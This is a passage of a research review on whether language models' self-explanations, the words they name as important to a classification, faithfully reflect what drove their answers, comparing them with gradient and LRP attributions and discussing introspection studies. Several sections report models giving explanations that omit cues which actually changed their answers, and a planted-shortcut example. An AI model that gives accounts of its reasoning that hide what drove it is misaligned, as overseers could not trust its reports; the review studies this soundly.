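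However, many of these changes are trivial. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" as the next word from 14.4% to 8.5%, so the model predicted "significant" (12.1%) instead. A model could hardly be expected to foresee this, and a person asked to explain an answer wouldn't mention "and" either.

Jiang and colleagues found lower but still substantial rates, from 9% to 68%, when they deleted words from the question and looked at the entire response. However, their measurement doesn't quite match the question they asked the model. They counted a word as influential if deleting it raised or lowered the average probability of the response's tokens by roughly 10% or more, but they asked the model whether the deletion would change the response's claim or its numbers. If deleting a word changes only the phrasing, the word can count as influential even though "no change"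 is the correct answer.

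## Are self-explanations more faithful than attributions computed from the model?

A low flip rate is hard to judge on its own, because a text may contain more evidence than any short list of words can cover. Comparing self-explanations with an attribution method on the same text, using the same number of words, is more informative. Fayyaz and colleagues found that attributions outperformed self-explanations after fine-tuning. Brandl and Eberle found that self-explanations did as well or better, and Randl and colleagues found no general advantage for attributions.

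All three studies tested a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and used gradient times input as an attribution method, so the choice of model or attribution method can't fully explain why their results disagree. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks, the fine-tuning and the way each study masked words.

### Attributions after fine-tuning

Fayyaz and colleagues explained the label the model predicted, including for texts it misclassified. The table shows the flip rates on e-SNLI after ten rounds of fine-tuning. Gradient saliency scores a word by its gradient, without multiplying by the word's vector.

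| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Attention weights | 44% | 31% | 30% |
| Gradient saliency | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| Gradient times input | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Human rationale | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Whole input | 69% | 57% | 81% |

The gradient methods did almost as well as the human rationales, while the words that Mistral and Llama 3 named changed fewer answers than random words did. Attributions had a smaller lead on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where the words the models named changed 7% to 11% of the answers and the best attribution changed 12% to 14%. For Llama 3, the difference was eight claims out of 300.

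Named words were compared with three attribution methods on three models and three datasets, giving 27 comparisons. The attribution method changed more answers in 22, fewer in three and the same number in two. Fayyaz and colleagues describe attributions as more faithful in every case, which is true only of the best attribution method for each model and dataset. Choosing the best of three methods after seeing the scores makes attributions look slightly more faithful than they are, but on e-SNLI the gap is much too large for that to matter.

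On e-SNLI, the highlights that agreed best with people mostly also changed the most answers. Gradient saliency had an F1 with human rationales of 50 for Mistral, 47 for Llama 2 and 45 for Llama 3, almost the same as its flip rates. This would be expected if fine-tuning had taught the models to rely on the words that people consider relevant. In one example, people had marked "dog" and "cat", and gradient times input picked out the same words in Llama 2, although the model had been fine-tuned only on labels.

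### When masking everything changes nothing

Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models partly because the test barely worked without it. Before fine-tuning, masking the entire input changed none of Mistral's or Llama 2's answers on e-SNLI. The models showed label collapse, in which a classifier gives nearly every text the same label. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the sentence pairs, although the dataset has three labels.

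If a model's answer doesn't depend on the text, the choice of highlighted words can't affect it, so a careful explanation scores the same as an arbitrary one. For Mistral, the three attribution methods scored 0%, the words the model named scored 1%, and the human rationales scored 0.7%. The faithful answer would have been that none of the words mattered much, but the prompt required the model to name a fixed number of important words.

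Llama 3 also collapsed towards "entailment", but masking the whole input still changed 79% of its answers, so it must usually have given blank text a different label. Masking the words it named changed 15% of its answers, compared with 18% for random words and 21% to 23% for words chosen by attributions. These rates are too close together for us to conclude much about either kind of explanation.

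The FEVER results were stranger. Before fine-tuning, masking random words changed 12.7% of Llama 3's answers, but masking everything changed only 1.3%. Masking the words the model named or the human rationales also changed 1.3%, while masking the words chosen by attribution methods changed 16% to 18%. Mistral's results were similar. The location of the masks may have mattered more than the choice of words. The model was asked to name words from the evidence, and people had marked their rationales there too, but the attribution methods ran on a prompt containing both the claim and the evidence. If the random words and the attributions sometimes covered part of the claim, masking them would have changed the question itself.

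Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have reached inconclusive results about faithfulness because the models had low accuracy. This probably explains some of the results, since several of the models Madsen and colleagues tested were inaccurate on several tasks. But Huang and colleagues also found that neither ChatGPT's word scores nor LIME was clearly more faithful, although ChatGPT was accurate on their film-review sentences.

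A model can also respond to the text and still predict the wrong label. On food recalls, the models in Randl and colleagues' study had a macro-averaged F1, which weights every class equally, of only 0.30 to 0.36, but their answers changed readily when words were missing. Masking the whole text is therefore a better way to diagnose label collapse than measuring accuracy.

### Accurate models without fine-tuning

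MedicalBios, the set of biographies of medical professionals, is the best dataset for comparing self-explanations with computed attributions on unmodified models, because the open models were already accurate on it and masking the whole text changed at least two-thirds of their answers.

| Words masked | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
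|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 19% | 9% | 21% | 14% | 37% | 16% |
| Attention weights | 25% | 12% | 25% | 14% | 22% | 11% |
| Gradient saliency | 30% | 16% | 37% | 17% | 27% | 15% |
| Gradient times input | 28% | 17% | 37% | 17% | 29% | 19% |
| Random words | 6% | 3% | 16% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Human rationale | 44% | 14% | 50% | 20% | 41% | 22% |

Before fine-tuning, attributions scored higher than self-explanations for Mistral and Llama 2, but the words Llama 3 named beat all three attribution methods and came close to the human rationales. Fine-tuning therefore isn't the only reason attributions did better in this study. With only about a hundred biographies, Llama 3's self-explanations beat gradient times input by roughly nine texts, and Llama 2's trailed it by about eighteen.

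Among the open models, Llama 3 also named the words that best matched those people marked on this dataset. The human rationales changed the most answers for all three models before fine-tuning, so a model could do well simply by naming words that people would mark.

Fine-tuning lowered nearly all the flip rates in the table by a third or more. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use more clues, so the remaining words could support the same label after the highlighted ones were masked. The smaller effect of masking the same number of words after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the words a model named beforehand are worse explanations.

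### Why did the named words do so badly?

According to Fayyaz and colleagues, the gap arises mainly because attributions come from the model's internal processes, while prompted answers may be plausible without being faithful. This is reasonable, but their experiment leaves at least two other interpretations open.

One possibility is that intensive training on one-word labels damaged the models' ability to explain on request. On e-SNLI, the words Llama 2 named still changed more answers than random words did, and their agreement with people had hardly changed. The words Llama 3 named changed fewer answers than random words did, and their agreement with people had fallen sharply. If lost instruction-following caused that fall, the result would describe this training procedure rather than self-explanations in general.

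The prompted lists may also have led to fewer masked words. The researchers treated the requested number of words as a maximum, so if two words in a five-word list weren't in the text, only three could be masked. Attributions and random selections always provide the full number.

This could explain an oddity in Mistral's results. After fine-tuning, the words it named agreed with people's choices better than random words did, with an F1 of 35 compared with 27, but masking them changed only 16% of its answers, compared with 27% for random words. A short but reasonable list would account for both figures more easily than a poor choice of words would. This remains a guess, because Fayyaz and colleagues don't report how many words each method masked.

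The wording of the request may matter too. For e-SNLI, the prompt supplied the label and asked for the words "most relevant to understanding the relationship between the premise and the hypothesis", not the words that had influenced the model's own answer. The attribution methods analysed how the model processed the classification prompt itself, so the study compares explanations of slightly different things.

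### The evidence for self-explanations

In the 2024 version of their study, Brandl and Eberle masked the self-explanation, the human rationale or the tokens with the highest scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, instead of counting flipped predictions. They found the three about equally faithful overall. Self-explanations were more faithful than LRP for some models and tasks and less faithful for others. Human rationales were sometimes more faithful than self-explanations, for example when Mistral was used to detect signs of excessive overtime.

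The three highlights were not always the same length. When Brandl and Eberle first asked for rationales for film reviews, they set no length limit, and a model returned 80% of the input, whereas people had marked about 30%. They then set a limit for the reviews but not for the forced-labour articles. For abuse of vulnerability, Llama 3.1 selected 23% of the tokens and people marked 5%. The LRP highlight was as long as the human one, so Llama 3.1's self-explanation masked more than four times as much text as LRP did. Mixtral, another open model, showed the opposite imbalance on one English set of film reviews, where it selected 14% of the tokens and people marked 29%.

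The revised study masks tokens step by step, so readers can compare highlights with the same number of tokens masked. The self-explanations were at least as faithful as the human rationales. Masking the first tokens from the self-explanations also lowered the probability more than masking the first tokens chosen by LRP or gradient times input.

That result depends on the order in which words are masked. A self-explanation is a list of words without scores, so Brandl and Eberle had to decide which to mask first. They used a greedy order, starting with the words that had the largest measured effect on the prediction. This favours self-explanations, because the test measures the same effect.

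The invented review "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden, but the music is lovely" shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a model labels it negative with a probability of 0.90 and names "plot", "dull", "acting" and "wooden". Masking "dull" lowers the probability to 0.75, masking "wooden" lowers it to 0.78, and masking both lowers it to 0.35. The other two words have no effect. Greedy ordering masks "dull" and "wooden" first, so the probability falls by 0.55 after two words. In random order, the average over the six possible pairs is

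(0.35 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.78 + 0.78 + 0.90) / 6 = 0.72

which is a fall of only 0.18. The model gave the same explanation both times. After all four words, the probability is 0.35 in either case, so the order matters only for the early part of the curve, where Brandl and Eberle found the clearest lead.

The greedy procedure effectively combines a self-explanation with occlusion, since the model chooses the words and a series of trials ranks them. With LRP and gradient times input, words are ranked only by the scores those methods compute. When Brandl and Eberle masked the self-explained words in random order instead, the effect was weaker. The greedy result shows that the list contains words that matter, but not that the model could have identified which of them mattered most.

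Step-by-step masking can also put an attribution at a disadvantage if it gives many words similar scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a method that spreads its scores over many words. In deletion tests, it ranked second among the methods compared on Llama and third on Mistral, and it did slightly worse in tests that add words back. The paper attributes these weaker results to small amounts of noise, which easily swap the order of words with similar scores. This explanation comes from the method's own developers, but it is plausible. A greedily ordered list avoids this problem because its order comes from the measured effects.

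Brandl and Eberle also kept only the texts that the models classified correctly. This makes little difference for English film reviews, where accuracy in the 2024 version was between 85% and 100%. It matters more for abuse of vulnerability, where the models classified only 39% to 65% of the articles correctly. Self-explanations for the misclassified articles may be less faithful, more faithful or equally faithful.

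### Masks spent on formatting

The attribution methods in Brandl and Eberle's study gave weight to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens every input. If such a token has the highest score, the test masks it first. The early part of the attribution curve then shows the effect of removing formatting, while the same part of the self-explanation curve shows the effect of removing words such as "dull".

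The same marker precedes both positive and negative reviews, so it can't by itself explain why two reviews received different labels. An attribution can accurately show what raised a label's score but poorly explain why the model chose that label over the alternative, which is what people usually ask.

In the 2024 version, Brandl and Eberle found a related problem with the prompt. LRP usually gave its highest scores to parts of the instruction, such as the question or the definition of a label. They calculated the scores from the value of the correct answer alone. An instruction to answer "positive" or "negative" probably raises the values of both words, so it looks important even though it doesn't favour either.

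A contrastive attribution reduces this problem by explaining the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose the instruction adds 3 points to both "negative" and "positive", while "dull" adds 1 point to "negative" and nothing to "positive". An ordinary attribution for "negative" ranks the instruction above "dull", 3 to 1, while a contrastive one gives the instruction 0 and "dull" 1. Comparing self-explanations only with ordinary attributions may therefore understate how well attribution can work.

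### Food recalls and film excerpts

Randl and colleagues masked a fifth of the tokens at a time, starting with the most important and breaking ties at random, and did not use greedy ordering. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with the least important tokens. If an explanation is faithful, the answer should then stay unchanged for as long as possible. They did not fine-tune their models.

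The researchers compared self-explanations with three attribution methods. One multiplies the last layer's attention weights by their gradients, and another is gradient times input. The third, which they devised, estimates how much each input would have to change to produce a given change in the output.

On the food recalls, the models changed their answers early when the most important tokens were removed first, whichever method had identified those tokens. In the reverse test, which removed the supposedly unimportant tokens first, only Llama 3 tended to keep its original answer. The extractive self-explanations, the experts' annotations and the researchers' own attribution method were the most faithful across the three models.

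The recall titles averaged only 95 characters, so a fifth of a title is probably enough to cover a word such as "salmonella", wherever the model lists it. Random tie-breaking therefore disadvantages self-explanations only slightly on short texts, though it could disadvantage them more on long articles.

Blank text again limited the test. When every token in a recall was masked, Gemma-2B always answered "biological", the most common hazard in the dataset. About 30% of its original answers were also "biological", so no explanation could change them. Gemma-7B answered "foreign bodies" for 92% of the blank texts. In 83% of cases, Llama 3 responded that the text was missing. However, the researchers masked Llama 3's texts with hash signs and Gemma's with a special token for unknown words, which may explain some of the difference.

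The result was less clear for the film-review excerpts, where extractive self-explanations and the attribution methods performed about equally well. For the two larger models, human annotations and the words that the model changed when it wrote a counterfactual did better.

Counterfactuals were less reliable on the food recalls, where the edited text changed the model's answer in only 11% to 41% of cases. Llama 3 often replaced the hazard with another from the same class, such as "salmonella" with "e. coli". These edits failed as counterfactuals, but the replaced word was still the right one to highlight, so Llama 3's counterfactual highlights were among the more faithful explanations on this task even though only 29% of its edits changed its answer.

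The self-explanations and human annotations did better than the attributions in the reverse test, which removes the least important tokens first. Randl and colleagues don't take this as proof of greater faithfulness, because attributions often assign high importance to punctuation. If a method ranks a full stop above "Alas", the test removes "Alas" before the full stop, so the answer changes sooner. Brandl and Eberle's attributions had the same problem with structural tokens.

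Even if attributions have no advantage over self-explanations, both kinds of explanation may be poor. When Randl and colleagues extended their work to models of up to 70 billion parameters in 2025, they still concluded that self-explanations don't fully and accurately follow a model's decision process.

### Methods that try the deletions first

The results of Doi and colleagues and of Teofili and colleagues show that attribution methods that repeatedly alter the text outperform self-explanations more clearly than gradients or LRP do. But these methods choose words by running trials much like the test that later evaluates them, so their better results are weaker evidence about whether a self-explanation describes the original computation.

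Comparing the two kinds of highlight directly doesn't show which is more faithful either. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues use attribution methods to compare the parts of the input that drive an answer with the parts its explanation emphasizes, and find that they often differ. This comparison treats the attribution for the answer as the reference, so a mismatch is a reason to doubt the explanation only to the extent that the attribution is reliable.

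### How the studies compare

The table leaves out Fayyaz and colleagues' results on e-SNLI and FEVER before fine-tuning, because label collapse makes them hard to interpret.

| Study | Models | Texts | Fine-tuned for the task | Order of masking | Examples kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT | Film-review sentences | No | By score, ties at random | All | No clear winner between named words, LIME and occlusion |
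| Randl and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 1.1-2B and 7B, Llama 3-8B | Food recalls, film-review excerpts | No | By score, ties at random | All | No general advantage for attributions |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024 | Mistral-7B, Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B | Medical biographies | No | All at once | All | Attributions ahead for two models, named words for Llama 3 |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024 | The same three | e-SNLI, FEVER, medical biographies | Yes | All at once | All | Best attribution ahead in all nine cases |
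| Brandl and Eberle, 2024 version | Llama 2-13B, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral | Film reviews, forced-labour articles | No | All at once | Correct answers | About equal |
| Brandl and Eberle, 2026 revision | Gemma 3-12B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-8B, Mistral-7B | Film reviews, forced-labour articles, climate claims | No | Greedy for named words, by score for attributions | Correct answers | Named words ahead for the first tokens masked |

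For classifiers fine-tuned on labels alone, gradient attributions seem more faithful than self-explanations, most clearly on e-SNLI. For unmodified models, neither is consistently more faithful. All the comparisons with gradients or LRP used small or medium-sized open models, because these methods need access to a model's internals. Mayne and colleagues tested much newer models, but compared the models' self-explanations with explanations written by other models, not with attributions.

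### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

A better experiment would compare three versions of one open model on a task it already does accurately, such as classifying film reviews. The first would stay unmodified. The second would be trained on the task's labels alone, as in Fayyaz and colleagues' study. The third would be trained on the same labels mixed with ordinary requests to list, quote and summarize, so that it would still be trained to follow instructions but not to identify which words explain a label.

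If the words the model named scored poorly only in the version trained on labels alone, the likely cause would be damaged instruction-following. If they scored equally poorly in both fine-tuned versions, the result would support Fayyaz and colleagues' view that a prompted answer reveals less about how the model classified the text than a gradient does. The comparison should also include how well the named words agree with human rationales, because fine-tuning might change which words the classifier relies on.

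Every highlight would need to cover the same number of whole words from the review. The researchers would first exclude the instruction and the structural tokens. If a model named only three usable words, they would cut the attribution, the human rationale and the random highlight for that review to three words. They would also include a contrastive attribution. Repeating the comparison without these corrections would show how much of each method's advantage came from list length or formatting.

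The researchers would first mask the whole review to check that the model's answers depend on the text at all. The main test would then mask all the words in each highlight at once, so the order of masking wouldn't matter. To plot a curve, the researchers could order the words in every highlight greedily, then repeat the test with the words in random order. If self-explanations led only when they alone were ordered greedily, the ordering procedure would explain their advantage.

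Two good highlights will share many words, so their scores may differ little. To separate them, the researchers could take two copies of a review, mask the shared words in both, and then mask the rest of one highlight in the first copy and the rest of the other in the second. Suppose a model names "dull", "wooden" and "plot", while an attribution picks "dull", "wooden" and "but". Both copies would lose "dull" and "wooden", so any difference in the scores would come from masking "plot" in one and "but" in the other.

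The experiment should primarily measure the change in the difference between the two labels' values, with flips as a secondary measure. It should keep all reviews in the sample and report results separately for right and wrong answers. It should also collect several self-explanations per review, because Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating one run of a language model as definitive. Fayyaz and colleagues turned off random sampling, which makes the answers repeatable but doesn't show whether another, equally typical list would have passed.

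A second test could avoid deleting words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turns attributions into sentences and compares them with a question-answering model's own explanations by how well each helps predict the model's behaviour. The same approach would work for reviews. An observer would see either the words the classifier named or the words the attribution selected, then predict the classifier's label for an edited review. If one kind of highlight did better on both this test and the deletion test, it would be hard to attribute its lead to the gaps that deletion leaves in the text.

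## Do models report their own reasons or guess what a person would highlight?

The words a model names could pass a deletion test for two reasons. On the *self-access hypothesis*, the model chooses the words using some information about what drove its answer. On the *imitation hypothesis*, it predicts which words a person would mark as reasons for the label, and these pass the test because the model also relied on them for its answer.

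The difference matters most when a classifier goes wrong. If a model has come to rely on an actor's name but picks its highlights by imitating people, it will still highlight words such as "dull", and the developer won't see the problem from its highlights.

### The argument for imitation

Randl and colleagues concluded in 2024 that self-explanations are faithful because they mimic human assessment. In their deletion tests, human annotations did about as well as self-explanations, although the annotators knew nothing about the models. If people can find the words that matter to Llama 3 without knowing anything about it, a model trained on human writing could do the same. In their 2025 follow-up, Randl and colleagues call an extractive self-explanation the model's "guess" based on its training data.

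Randl and colleagues also compared self-explanations with attributions. On food recalls, the words the models named correlated with gradient times input, but on film-review excerpts they correlated with none of the three attribution methods. The human annotations showed the same pattern. The researchers infer that the correlation on food recalls is indirect. A word such as "salmonella" is such obvious evidence that experts can mark it, models can name it and gradients can give it a high score independently of one another.

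This argument shows that imitation could have produced the results, but not that it did. A model that accurately reported its reasons would show the same pattern if those reasons were the ones people give. The missing correlation on film reviews is weaker evidence against self-access than it looks, because attributions often give high scores to punctuation and so would correlate poorly with any sensible list of words.

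Madsen and colleagues made the point more cautiously. The same network produces the label and the explanation, so in principle it could access or simulate its own classification when it explains, but it may not need to. If a model imitates humans well enough in both tasks, its explanation will agree with its classification and be faithful without any self-knowledge. Imitation would also explain why it hardly mattered whether they asked Llama 2-70B what "you" or "a human" would need, but the model may have treated the two questions as the same request.

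### A review on which the hypotheses disagree

Ordinary sentiment examples can't show whether a model reports its own reasons or guesses what a person would highlight, because it would name obvious words such as "dull" and "wooden" either way. Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness only for correct predictions, where the model's reasons and a person's highlights are more likely to overlap because a correct label usually has support that people would recognize.

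Tests with an observer have a similar problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models tried to predict a classifier's labels for film reviews. Their predictions matched the correct label nearly 100% of the time, with or without an explanation. The models could already work out the label from the review, so an explanation could add little. Explanations made more difference on harder tasks.

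The hypotheses predict different explanations when a classifier relies on something that people wouldn't give as a reason. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) creates such cases by planting actors' names in training reviews, as in "Excitedly I begin watching the movie starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off immediately". Parts of the later attention layers focus on the name and change the prediction, and the model in effect forms a label before processing the whole review.

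Suppose the name appeared only in positive training reviews, and the classifier labels this review "positive" with a probability of 0.90. A researcher then asks for the most important word or name.

| Hypothesis | Predicted highlight | Probability of "positive" once masked | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-access | "Morgan Freeman" | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Imitation | "Excitedly" | 0.85 | 0.05 |

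A person asked to justify the label "positive" would naturally highlight "excitedly", but masking that word barely changes the model's prediction, while masking the name reverses it.

The example needs a control, because some people might mark a popular actor as a reason to like a film. The researcher could give the same review and label to a copy of the model that never learned the shortcut. If that copy also names Morgan Freeman, the original model's answer isn't evidence that it can access its own reasons. An answer of "Excitedly" would also be hard to interpret, because the training that planted the shortcut may have made the model worse at explaining itself, as may have happened in Fayyaz and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

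### What do explanations of wrong answers mention?

Wrong predictions seem a promising place to look for signs that a model can report its own reasons, because something in the text may have misled it. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared the free-text explanations DeepSeek-R1 gave for its right and wrong answers when classifying film reviews (IMDB), news articles (AG News) and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies (WikiOntology).

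Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks to decide which words an explanation should mention. A linear classifier gives each word a weight for each label and multiplies it by the word's prominence in the text. The product shows how far the word counted for or against the label. Patil took the five strongest words on each side and calculated what share of them appeared in R1's explanation. The results below use logistic regression, one of the two kinds of linear classifier in the study.

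| Dataset | Supporting words, R1 right | Supporting words, R1 wrong | Contradicting words, R1 right | Contradicting words, R1 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |
| AG News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| WikiOntology | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |

Explanations of correct answers mention more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of wrong answers do, a pattern Patil calls *support-contra asymmetry*. Patil takes it as a sign that explanations follow the evidence in the text and are not purely made up afterwards.

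The interpretation of this pattern depends on which label the words support or contradict, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its most detailed definition uses the linear classifier's predicted label. Suppose a review is negative, the linear classifier gets it right, and R1 wrongly answers "positive". The word "lovely" then contradicts the linear classifier's label but supports R1's, so if R1 mentions "lovely", it is giving evidence for its own answer.

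A masking experiment on AG News supports this reading. R1 was 85.4% accurate after Patil removed random words and 87.7% after he removed the contradicting words. Compared with random removal, removing the contradicting words made 270 wrong answers right and 98 right answers wrong. If those words had been evidence against R1's wrong answers, removing them should have made the errors harder to correct.

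On this reading, the asymmetry fits both hypotheses. A model that can access its own reasons might name "lovely" because the word misled it, while a model that imitates people would name it because a person defending the label "positive" would. Patil acknowledges that the linear classifiers are an outside standard and don't reveal R1's own reasons. Removing the supporting words lowered R1's accuracy by only 0.6 points more than removing random words did, so those words were seldom decisive. Wrong answers would be more informative if researchers also asked people, or another model, to justify the same wrong label.

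### Cues that change answers but go unmentioned

A researcher can also add a cue to the prompt, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran the classic test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the answer options in a multiple-choice prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). Such cues drew GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers and lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' written explanations supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

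We would expect this if the models were imitating human explanations, since people rarely justify an answer by its position in a list. But the reasoning was free text, written before the answer, and both models are long out of date. The models may also have omitted information they had because explanations don't normally include it.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B directly whether the hint affected its answer. The hints changed about half of its answers, but without special training the model reported a change only 8.6% of the time. Because the question was about the hint itself, the low rate is unlikely to reflect a view that hints don't belong in explanations, so this is stronger evidence that the model lacked the information or couldn't use it.

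*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out a cue. It takes reasoning that failed to mention a cue and tests it again by replacing it with meaningless filler. In many settings, more than 20% of these texts counted as faithful on this second test, rising to 60% for Llama 3.2-3B with one kind of hint. In these cases, the reasoning was incomplete but still relevant to the answer. This defence doesn't apply to a highlight that the model gives after its label, because the highlight can't have contributed to the label.

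Tests with cues are also becoming less useful. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow misleading cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

People are often reluctant to cite someone's race or sex as a reason for a judgement. If models' explanations only copied acceptable reasons, they should be especially misleading when a prediction depends on those attributes. Data from Mayne and colleagues, who asked models to guess from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, can be used to test this. Changing a person's education or occupation made the explanation more likely to mislead every observer, but changing their race or sex did not. This is evidence against the idea that explanations only copy acceptable reasons, although the models may have given race and sex little weight.

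### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

An explanation is evidence of self-access only if an outsider with the same text and label couldn't have produced it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that an experiment can easily miss this requirement. In an earlier study, Llama 3.1-8B seemed able to read its own internal activations because, after seeing some examples, it could predict labels calculated from those activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input words' initial vectors, before the network had processed them, and these predicted the labels as well as Llama or better. When Singh and colleagues broke the connection between the labels and the meaning of the texts, Llama did little better than always giving the most common label.

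The natural control for a self-explanation is to replace it with an explanation from another source. Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models and found that self-explanations had a small advantage. The table shows the share of observers' prediction errors that each kind of explanation eliminated.

| Model family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
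| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

An outsider's explanation therefore provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so any capable model that had given the same answer could have supplied most of what made the explanations useful. The remaining 5% to 12% is consistent with self-access. The Gemma result matters because the Gemma models didn't reason in writing before they answered, so they couldn't have taken their explanations from a hidden text. The tasks were binary classification, but the explanations were free text.

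A model's similarity to itself could alone also give it a small advantage over a model from another family. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about this. One group had found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models with the same training. Critics replied that models generally predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself.

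*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore uses a stricter test. It asks 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, and counts an answer as introspection only if the answer predicts the model's own probabilities better than it predicts those of a nearly identical model. The models, which had no special training for the task, failed this test.

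Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B predicted how hints affected its own answers better than Llama 3.1-8B did, after both were trained on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour. On new questions, Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama's 58.1%. This is the clearest evidence that a model has special access to how particular input words affect its answers, but Qwen could have this advantage without any record of the original computation. Judging whether a hint changed Qwen's answer is much easier if you know what Qwen would answer without the hint, and a copy of Qwen can find that out by answering the question.

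Another of their experiments supports the similarity objection. They trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1-8B. The older, closely related Llama 3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama 3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, a difference within the margin of error. Qwen scored 70.3.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested a much wider range of behaviour and found that models had no advantage in predicting their own. In one case, Gemma 3-27B misread a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other. Each model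 predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

The disagreement with Li and colleagues may arise because a model can work out its answer to a multiple-choice question in a single step but can't as easily simulate 30 long responses to an edited prompt. If so, highlighting a short review is closer to the case where Li and colleagues found an advantage, since the label is often a single word.

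*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested models on predicting their own behaviour rather than explaining it, and also found that they had no advantage over another model. When models saw a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did next. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting their behaviour from the same records, reached 0.28.

Fayyaz and colleagues, like Brandl and Eberle, used human rationales from annotators who had no access to the model, though neither study swapped highlights between models. A model with useful access to its own reasons should identify the words it relied on better than those annotators do. None of Fayyaz and colleagues' three open models did so on the medical biographies, though the models' word lists may have been too short, or the annotators may already have found nearly everything the models relied on. Brandl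 and Eberle's models did at least as well as the annotators, but only on texts where the two hypotheses tend to predict the same words.

Kalyvas and colleagues found that asking models to list the key evidence first brought their edits closer to human rationales, but also made the edits less likely to change the model's own label. Part of the reason may be that these edits were also smaller, but the result is a hint that explanations resembling human rationales are not necessarily faithful.

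### Reasons that nobody could guess

If a model's reasons are arbitrary, guessing what a person would highlight won't help it report them. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) applied this idea to classifying strings of five words, with labels that followed rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". After fine-tuning, GPT-3 followed ten such rules with over 90% accuracy, even on inputs altered to mislead it. When asked to state the rule in its own words, it was right in none of 200 cases.

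GPT-4, which learned from labelled examples in the prompt without fine-tuning, stated about 72% of the rules correctly in a test limited to the three kinds of rule it followed best. This is weaker evidence that the model has access to its own reasons, because anyone who saw the examples could have worked out the rule. GPT-3 also had examples in the prompt and still couldn't describe the pattern, so its failure may reflect a general weakness at explaining rather than a lack of access to its reasons.

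Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found much better self-reports in a newer model, GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on choices made by 100 imaginary characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. Each character had random preferences about five attributes, so one might want a small flat with low ceilings. The training data included the choices but not the preferences.

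The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o, in a fresh conversation, how heavily it weighed each attribute. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights they estimated from its choices. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning reached only 0.10, so common sense about what people want can't explain the result. The model also couldn't have inferred the weights from its earlier choices, because the conversation didn't contain any.

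This is the best evidence here that a language model can report influences on its answers that a person wouldn't guess. Its relevance to highlights is limited because, as Singh and colleagues note, the reports may come from stored knowledge about the model's own preferences and not from monitoring a decision as it happens. A film-review classifier with that kind of knowledge might correctly report that it generally counts "Morgan Freeman" in a film's favour, but be unable to tell whether the name or "Excitedly" decided its label for a particular review.

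## Can training or a different request make self-explanations more faithful?

Ordinary training gives a language model little practice at explaining itself faithfully. Developers could measure which words change a model's answers and train it to name them. Users could also ask for a different kind of explanation, such as an edited version of the text that they can run through the model themselves.

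### Training a model to name influential words

In December 2025, Doi and colleagues tried to improve the poor results of the untrained Tulu 2 models. For each training text, they used occlusion to find the word that most influenced the model's own label, and built an explanation around it. In "I hate waking up early", that word would be "hate".

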